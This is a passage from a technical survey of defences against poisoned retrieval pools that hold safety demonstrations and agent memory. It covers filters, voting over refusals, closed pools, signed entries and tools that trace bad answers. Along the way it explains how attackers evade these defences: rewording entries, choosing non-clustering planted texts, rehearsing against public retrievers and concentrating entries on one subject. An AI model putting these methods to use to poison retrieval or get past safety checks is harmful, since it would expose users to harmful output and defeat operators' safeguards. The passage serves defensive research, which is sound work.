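Removing near-copies restores the honest majority in the fourth row if the system has retrieved spare entries to replace them. The attacker can evade this by rewording the entries, but a limit of one entry per source restores the majority again. The attacker then needs three accounts that look independent, so how well the limit works depends on how well the operator checks who is behind each account.

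A limit per source could also keep honest entries from being counted. Safety Context Retrieval takes its starting pool of 50,000 refusals from one dataset, and a strict limit would give them a single vote between them. The operator would have to apply the limit only to outside contributors, or treat the person who reported each jailbreak as the source.

*GuardRAG*, which presents a filter that starts by removing near-copies, also measures how quickly the other defences fail. Each defence received ten candidate texts, three or five of them planted using PoisonedRAG. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three question sets.

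| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 31 | 71 | 81 |
| RobustRAG | 27 | 33 | 28 | 70 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 17 | 41 | 15 | 40 |
| GuardRAG | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

With Llama-2, RobustRAG helped a lot against three planted texts but very little against five. With GPT-4o, it didn't help at all. ReliabilityRAG made GPT-4o easier to fool when half the texts were planted. The planted texts agree with one another and many honest ones don't contain the answer, so the largest consistent set is probably the attacker's. If so, ReliabilityRAG discards the honest texts before they reach the model.

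### Filters and the signals they use

Filters are meant to remove planted items before the model reads them. Each relies on planted text differing from honest text in some measurable way.

RAGPart, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, assumes the poison sits in a small part of a document. It cuts each document into N fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the embeddings of every combination of k fragments. The system searches once with each combination and keeps the documents that come up most often. With N = 5 and k = 3, there are ten combinations. If two fragments are poisoned, nine combinations contain at least one, but only three contain both. Averaging should dilute a single poisoned fragment, so most of the ten searches should be sound.

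The voting guarantee behind this idea applies only when the system selects one document. A system that selects several can return a planted document that never ranks first if it appears often enough. In tests on two question sets, RAGPart reduced attacks slightly more than RAGMask, the token-hiding defence from the same work, but did slightly more damage to ordinary retrieval.

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for matches that are fragile. Their system repeatedly hides random tokens in a passage or switches off random parts of the encoder. Each time, it computes a gradient g, which shows how the similarity score would respond to small changes in some of the retriever's parameters. It then measures how well the gradients agree:

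consistency = |mean of g| / √(mean of |g|²)

Two gradients of equal length score 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. Passages with low consistency or a few very unusual gradients are ranked lower. The reasoning is that text optimised to fool a retriever often depends on a few tokens, so the match changes sharply when those tokens are removed.

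Attacks succeeded 76–91% of the time without a defence and never with ProGRank, as judged by a language model. However, each question's search pool held only 50 honest passages, and all three attacks used computer-optimised text. Yin and colleagues do not claim that every planted passage is fragile, and a fluent example that repeats a likely request may well not be fragile.

GuardRAG looks for planted texts that resemble one another. It retrieves ten texts instead of five, drops near-copies with a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, and sorts the rest into clusters. Among clusters of at least three texts, it deletes the one with the highest value of

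suspicion = relevance × ln(size + 1) × compactness

In 896 of 900 test cases, planted texts were closer to one another than to the honest ones. A filter based on this closeness complements a vote among five texts, because it acts only when three or more are planted, which is when the vote fails.

The next table compares what the filters cost and how they fared against attackers who knew about them.

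| Filter | Cost without an attack | Attackers who know the filter |
|---|---|---|
| RAGPart and RAGMask | Small loss in finding relevant documents | No attack built around either filter |
| ProGRank | Answer quality fell from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA and from 0.24 to 0.20 on MS MARCO, but rose from 0.18 to 0.23 on Natural Questions | 2–3% success |
| GuardRAG | Accuracy was 90% on ordinary text, but 72% when honest texts paraphrased one another | 23% success, down from 77% with no defence |

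Pathmanathan and colleagues created a new attack that produces readable text, but they trained it to fool the retriever, not their filters. GuardRAG's 23% came from an attacker who generated 15 candidate texts and used feedback from the filter to choose five that did not cluster. ProGRank's result against informed attackers looks better, but it comes from the same small candidate pools. These defences all did better in their own tests than most defences did in the 2025 benchmark, where adding honest texts usually worked better.

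The signals suit facts better than safety examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their filters cannot catch a sentence such as "The capital of France is Berlin", because it is the kind of text that a question about France's capital should retrieve. A stored request with a compliant answer is likewise the kind of text that a similar request should retrieve. GuardRAG, by contrast, might delete the examples that protect the model, because the refusals that Safety Context Retrieval has added against a new jailbreak would be numerous, similar to each other and relevant to a query that uses it.

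### Putting a refusal to the vote

A model either refuses or complies, so RobustRAG's majority vote and its guarantee could apply directly. The system would show the model each retrieved demonstration separately with the query, check whether each response starts as a refusal, and follow the majority. It could stop each response after a few words to save computation. With only one demonstration in each prompt, an attacker could not exploit the order of the demonstrations.

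The main difficulty is that demonstrations work together. In the theory of Wei and colleagues, each refusal multiplies the odds that the model behaves safely. Suppose a jailbreak has made harmful behaviour ten times as likely as safe behaviour, and each refusal multiplies the odds of safe behaviour by e, or about 2.7. With r refusals in the prompt,

odds of safe behaviour = e^r / 10

Five refusals together give a 94% chance of a safe response, while one refusal alone gives 21%. If the system tested the five refusals separately, the model would probably comply each time, and the vote would be 5–0 for complying even though nobody had tampered with the pool. Reading the examples together is not robust either, because if two of the five are planted and each cancels one refusal, the chance of a safe response falls from 94% to 21%.

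These numbers are invented, and a single refusal did protect Vicuna well against one jailbreak. But even three retrieved refusals did not protect Qwen against Skeleton Key, and a vote among single examples would presumably do no better. An operator could easily test this by running known jailbreaks with one demonstration at a time.

Voting by groups lets the model read several demonstrations together, but the vote can withstand fewer planted examples. If nine demonstrations form three groups of three, and one planted example is enough to flip its group, the vote withstands one planted example but not two in different groups. A vote among nine separate demonstrations would withstand four.

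Requiring more than a bare majority before the model complies makes harmful answers harder to force but harmless requests easier to block. Suppose the system complies only if at least t of five votes favour it. If the honest examples all refuse a harmful request, an attacker needs t planted examples to get an answer. If they all comply with a harmless request, the attacker needs 6 − t planted refusals to block it. With t = 4, unsafe compliance takes four planted examples and over-refusal takes only two. The two numbers always add up to six, so an operator cannot raise both by changing t.

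Voting is hard to apply to Class-RAG, even though classifiers already produce verdicts, because Class-RAG always retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples. If the classifier judged the prompt four times, each time with one example, and copied that example's label, every vote would be a 2–2 tie. The system would have to drop this quota and lose the protection it gives.

A vote is also weakest when a jailbreak is new and the pool has few honest examples close to the query. The nearest honest examples may lead to the wrong answer even without planted entries. In a mixed pool like Han's, a harmful request disguised as a table to be edited could retrieve five genuine examples of helping with tables, and the vote would be 5–0 to comply.

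RobustRAG's token-by-token version suggests a partial remedy, because it ignores the passages when the top token's lead is too small. A safety system could likewise let the model respond without examples when the vote is close or the best matches score poorly. That is reasonable for a model with strong safety training, but it would leave a model like Han's with no protection against the new jailbreak.

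## Which search-engine defences carry over to safety examples

According to Castillo and Davison, search engines rank a page by its relevance to the query and by its authority, which is the same for every query. Many defences against web spam protect the authority score. The retrievers in Han's system and in Safety Context Retrieval score only relevance, so an entry only has to match the request closely to be shown to the model.

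| Web defence | What it needs | What a safety pool has | Nearest working equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust spreading from checked pages | Links that honest authors seldom give to spam | No links | Trust in known reviewers and contributors |
| Independent links and user behaviour | Many people with no reason to mislead | Few votes, some of them from attackers | A judgement by someone other than the person asking |
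| Duplicate removal | A way to compare texts | Embeddings of every entry | The same, plus a check for similar requests with opposite responses |
| Secret ranking signals | Signals that outsiders cannot test | Often a public retriever | Secret test requests |
| Human raters | A way to extend a few judgements to millions of pages | Sometimes few enough entries to read them all | Review of each entry before use |
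| Demotion or removal | Spammers who lose money without visitors | Full power to delete, but little deterrence | Fast removal after tracing the entry |

### Trust and votes without links

TrustRank passes trust along links, but demonstrations do not link to one another. Letting a new entry inherit trust from similar checked entries instead would be a mistake, because an attacker could copy the request from a trusted refusal and attach a helpful answer. If the system embeds only requests, the copy has the same embedding as the original and would inherit as much trust as any entry can.

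Trust can instead pass from staff to contributors they have checked. But a contributor can submit good entries for months and then a bad one, much as some spammers built plausible review sites before filling them with spam. Every entry therefore still needs review, though a good record may justify reviewing a contributor's entries sooner.

User behaviour is less useful to a safety pool than to a search engine. Most searchers want good results, so their choices are some evidence of quality. But somebody who asks for harmful help and gets it is also satisfied, so ranking entries by user approval could promote planted entries. Complaints about refusals are also hard to interpret, because they come both from people the system wrongly refused and from people it rightly refused.

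Safety Context Retrieval sends the undisguised request to a separate protected model and uses that model's judgement. This is a reasonable substitute for an independent vote, although two models with similar training may make the same mistake.

### Copies, contradictions and agreement

Duplicate removal carries over most easily. In a safety pool, an operator could also compare each new entry with its nearest neighbours and hold it for review if the responses conflict, because when two nearly identical requests have opposite responses, one response is probably wrong. This related check would make little sense on the web, where two pages can disagree about a subject without either being spam.

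This check would catch a planted copy of a refused request, and it would have caught the conflicting labels on the two sentences about a surgeon's hand in Class-RAG's library. It would also raise false alarms, because a request to recover one's own password differs by only a word or two from a request to recover a neighbour's. If no existing entry is similar to a new one, the check has nothing to compare it with.

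Agreement between entries is a much less reliable warning sign. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a detector that looks for the same influential words in several retrieved texts. With balanced settings, it caught about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks on three models and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. False alarms rose to 39% when at least three honest texts supported the same answer, though that test had only 17 questions. A pool of refusals would be even harder for TRACE, because nearly every honest entry gives the same response in similar words.

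### Rehearsing against a public retriever

A web spammer cannot run Google's ranking system privately, so they have to publish a page and wait to see where it ranks, which also gives Google a chance to notice it. But many retrieval systems use an encoder that anyone can download. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which uses the public retriever UAE-Large-V1. An attacker can test thousands of wordings on such a retriever in private before submitting one entry.

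The attacker still has to guess which other entries are in the pool, unless the pool is public. Safety Context Retrieval and RAG-Pref both draw on public datasets, so anyone could rebuild most of their pools and calculate which examples a given request would retrieve.

Hiding the retriever would not help much, as the PoisonedRAG results showed, and the examples may also be hard to hide. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, a community that publishes security advice for AI developers, covers hidden context in its 2026 list of the ten main risks. Hidden context is material, such as system prompts, that developers give to a model without showing it to users, and retrieved demonstrations seem to fit this description. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the list advises developers to assume that people could discover this material, and not to rely on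 it alone to enforce a policy.

An operator can more easily keep a set of harmful and harmless test requests secret, and run them after each change to the pool. The tests never appear in a user's conversation, so a user cannot get the model to repeat them.

### An attacker who chooses the query

A search engine can tolerate some spam if most searches return good results. A pool of safety examples can still have a serious failure when its average results are good, because the attacker chooses what to ask.

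Suppose a pool holds 50,000 refusals, 50 on each of 1,000 subjects, and an attacker adds 50 examples of compliance. The pool is still 99.9% clean. For simplicity, assume users ask about every subject equally often and the system picks four entries at random from those on the right subject.

| Where the 50 planted entries go | Share of all queries that retrieve at least one | Share on a poisoned subject |
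|---|---|---|
| One in each of 50 subjects | 0.39% | 7.8% |
| All in one subject | 0.09% | 94% |

In the second row, the poisoned subject has 50 honest entries and 50 planted ones. The chance that all four retrieved entries are honest is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.06

which leaves a 94% chance of at least one planted entry. Measured over all queries, the concentrated attack looks four times milder than the scattered one. For an attacker who asks only about the poisoned subject, it is twelve times more likely to work. Real retrievers rank by similarity, so an attacker who matched the wording of the later request would need far fewer than 50 entries.

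Even on the web, a random sample can understate the problem. Castillo and Davison point out that top search results are much more likely to be spam than a randomly chosen page, because spammers target them first. An operator should therefore test each subject separately and report the worst result as well as the average.

That still covers only the subjects somebody thought to test, and it would miss entries planted in a phrasing that only the attacker uses. One way to look for such entries is to list those that normal traffic never retrieves. Many would be legitimate examples of rare jailbreaks, but the list should be much shorter than the pool.

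### The case for a closed pool

The comparison with web search may be misleading. Castillo and Davison distinguish the open web from the "closed Web", a small number of carefully maintained collections that a search engine can fully trust. A search engine has to deal with both, but the operator of a safety pool can have staff write every entry and accept nothing from anyone else. There would then be no spammers to outrank or to identify through votes or secret signals.

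Staff can also read the whole pool. At one minute per entry, one person can read 500 entries in about a day, while 50,000 entries take 833 hours, or about four weeks for five people. The tests with two fixed refusals and with 107 written rules showed that small collections can be effective, though the rules also increased over-refusal. After the review, the operator can freeze the pool and release it with the model.

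The argument for a closed pool of examples is very strong for a service whose risks change slowly. A closed pool would prevent false reports, planted conversations and most other attacks by outsiders.

It would leave some weaknesses. Staff can plant poisoned entries, and they may build the initial pool from someone else's dataset. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists insiders, the data used to fill a collection and unverified suppliers among the possible sources of poisoned data. A reviewer who spends one minute on each entry will also miss some poisoned ones.

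In a mixed pool like Han's, an attacker could still disguise a harmful request so that it retrieves legitimate examples of helping. If the pool is public and frozen, the attacker can keep testing disguises for as long as they like.

### Reports at the weekend and records by the thousand

The harder problem for a closed pool is that review delays updates, and operators choose retrieval largely because it is quick to update. Suppose a service receives 200 jailbreak reports a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take about 33 hours of work a day, which a large company could afford. But if the reviewers don't work weekends, a new jailbreak could spread from Friday evening until Monday. Most operators would be tempted to add the reports automatically and check them later.

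A compromise is to limit what an unreviewed entry can do. A temporary pool could accept only refusals written by a protected model and delete each one after two days unless a reviewer approves it. False reports could still block harmless requests for two days at a time, and an attacker could keep filing them. But nobody could use the pool to add an example of compliance. Urgent fixes could also take effect at once, which *Membrane* prevents by giving unvetted entries a very low weight.

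Agent memory is harder to close to attackers. If 10,000 users each give an agent five tasks a day and it saves a record of every task, it creates 50,000 records a day, as many as Safety Context Retrieval's whole starting pool and too many for any team to read. Operators also have no filter equivalent to accepting only refusals, because a record that recommends skipping a check can look like a record of any other successful task. An operator could keep reviewed safety examples in a separate store that the agent cannot write to, but a bad record in the agent's working memory could still lead it to do something unsafe.

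The closed-pool argument is therefore most convincing for chat models and guards that need a few hundred stable examples, and least convincing for agents that are supposed to learn from every task.

### Signed entries and official guidance

Good provenance records are necessary for an open pool and useful for a closed one. The record for a safety example should list who or what wrote the request and the response, since a reported jailbreak often combines an attacker's request with a protected model's refusal. It should also list the reviewer and the approval date.

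The reviewer can then sign the entry with a secret key, so the retriever can reject anything unsigned or altered. The signature has to cover the request, the response and the label together. If it covered only the text, an attacker with access to RAG-Pref's storage could move a validly signed attack from the dispreferred pool to the preferred one. A valid signature shows that somebody approved the entry, but the approval may have been a mistake.

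The OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2025 guidance recommends much of this for retrieval systems in general. It advises developers to set detailed controls on who can access stored data, accept data only from trusted and verified sources, audit the collection regularly for poisoning, and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in white text on a résumé, and recommends software that detects hidden text. That software would not catch a poisoned demonstration that contains no hidden text.

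The rule about trusted sources also needs adapting, since applying it strictly would exclude attackers' prompts from a library of jailbreaks. It makes more sense to apply the rule to whoever approved an entry than to whoever wrote the prompt.

OWASP's 2026 list of risks still includes weaknesses in embeddings and vector stores. SC Media reports that this category covers poisoned retrieval results and the technology behind AI memory. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked its experts' ranking of risks against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, giving an AI system more permissions or autonomy than it needs, came third. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity concludes that organisations should limit what a fooled agent can reach.

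Limiting permissions is a good defence for agents with poisoned memories. An agent without permission to transfer money cannot transfer it, whatever its past records contain. This defence does not stop a chat model from writing harmful instructions, because writing needs no special permission.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines common terms for attacks and classifies them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An operator could use these categories to state which attackers a pool should withstand, such as an outsider who can file reports and knows the retriever but cannot change labels.

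### Tracing a bad response

When a bad response does get through, the operator needs to know which entry caused it. Tran and colleagues distinguish tools that trace an output to a stretch of the model's input from tools that trace it to a stored document. RAGOrigin, the system in *Who Taught the Lie?*, traces to documents. Given a question and the wrong answer, it works as follows:

1. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in batches of five, stopping when only half the batches have produced the wrong answer.
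2. It gives each text in those batches a responsibility score.
3. It sorts the scores into two clusters and blames the texts in the higher one.

The score for a text u is the average of three measures, each adjusted to the same scale:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the text's similarity to the question. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer.

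Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on nine attacks and five question sets. After they deleted the texts it identified as poisoned, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. RAGForensics, an older tool, uses a language model to pick out the poisoned texts. Four attacks that make a system refuse to answer still succeeded 55–97% of the time against it, because instructions in the planted texts misled that model. RAGOrigin's result on these four is encouraging for safety pools, where planted refusals are a likely form of attack. Tracing one answer took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

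A search for planted texts has to go beyond the ones retrieved. If an attacker has planted ten texts and the system retrieves five, deleting those five lets the system retrieve the other five. A version of RAGOrigin that examined only the top five texts missed up to 80% of the planted ones. One likely reason is that the method always splits the texts into two clusters, so when all five are planted, it labels some of them as clean.

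The stopping rule could fail in a safety pool because it assumes that clean texts do not produce the bad answer. A model with no safety training, or one facing a strong jailbreak, might comply whichever examples it reads. Every batch would then produce the bad answer, so the search would keep going through the pool. Sometimes there is also no poisoned entry to find, because the model complied for lack of a relevant refusal.

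A simpler method reruns the query with parts of the input removed. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) present RAGCharacter, a system that saves the exact prompt behind each answer. If somebody flags an answer, RAGCharacter hides one retrieved passage at a time, then single sentences and phrases within the most suspicious passage, and checks when the bad answer disappears. Cui and Liu scored how closely the text it identified matched the planted text, with 1 being a perfect match. Average scores for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO.

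This precision lets an operator cut one false sentence from a useful document. It matters less for demonstrations, since an operator would normally delete a planted example whole. But hiding each entry in turn takes little compute when there are only four. The operator should also rerun the query with the next-ranked entry in the hidden one's place, because the live system would make that substitution after a deletion.

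RAGCharacter might miss some attacks that cause over-refusal, because it looks for answers that match text in a retrieved passage. Under the simpler version of PoisonedRAG, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini gave no answer to 93% of the Natural Questions test questions and a traceable wrong answer to only 6%. If the planted text caused some of those non-answers, RAGCharacter would not trace them.

### Reports, removal and repair

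Both tracing studies assume that users report bad answers honestly. In a safety system, someone who plants an entry and gets a harmful response has no reason to report it, so the operator has to find the response through monitoring. A dishonest user could also report a correct refusal as a fault. An accurate tracer would then identify the good examples that produced the refusal, and an automatic system might delete them. So someone needs to decide whether a response was wrong before tracing it to an entry.

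Google partly guards against mistaken removals by notifying the owners of sites it penalises under its site reputation policy and letting them ask for reconsideration. A pool operator could similarly set a suspect entry aside instead of deleting it, then run the secret tests with and without it. If the model answers harmful requests only when the entry is missing, the entry was probably helping the model refuse them.

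Once the operator has confirmed that an entry is malicious, they can use the provenance record to find other entries to inspect, such as those from the same account or import, and the retrieval log to find which past queries received the malicious entry. Deleting it takes effect at the next query, but the operator may still need to add refusals on the subject, because the deletion does not restore any examples that the attacker managed to have removed.

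To rerun old queries, the operator must keep the full text of each one, including sensitive questions from people who did nothing wrong. A log that stores only entry numbers and times is better for privacy and still shows how often the system used a bad entry, but without the users' questions the operator cannot reproduce the failure or check that the repair worked.
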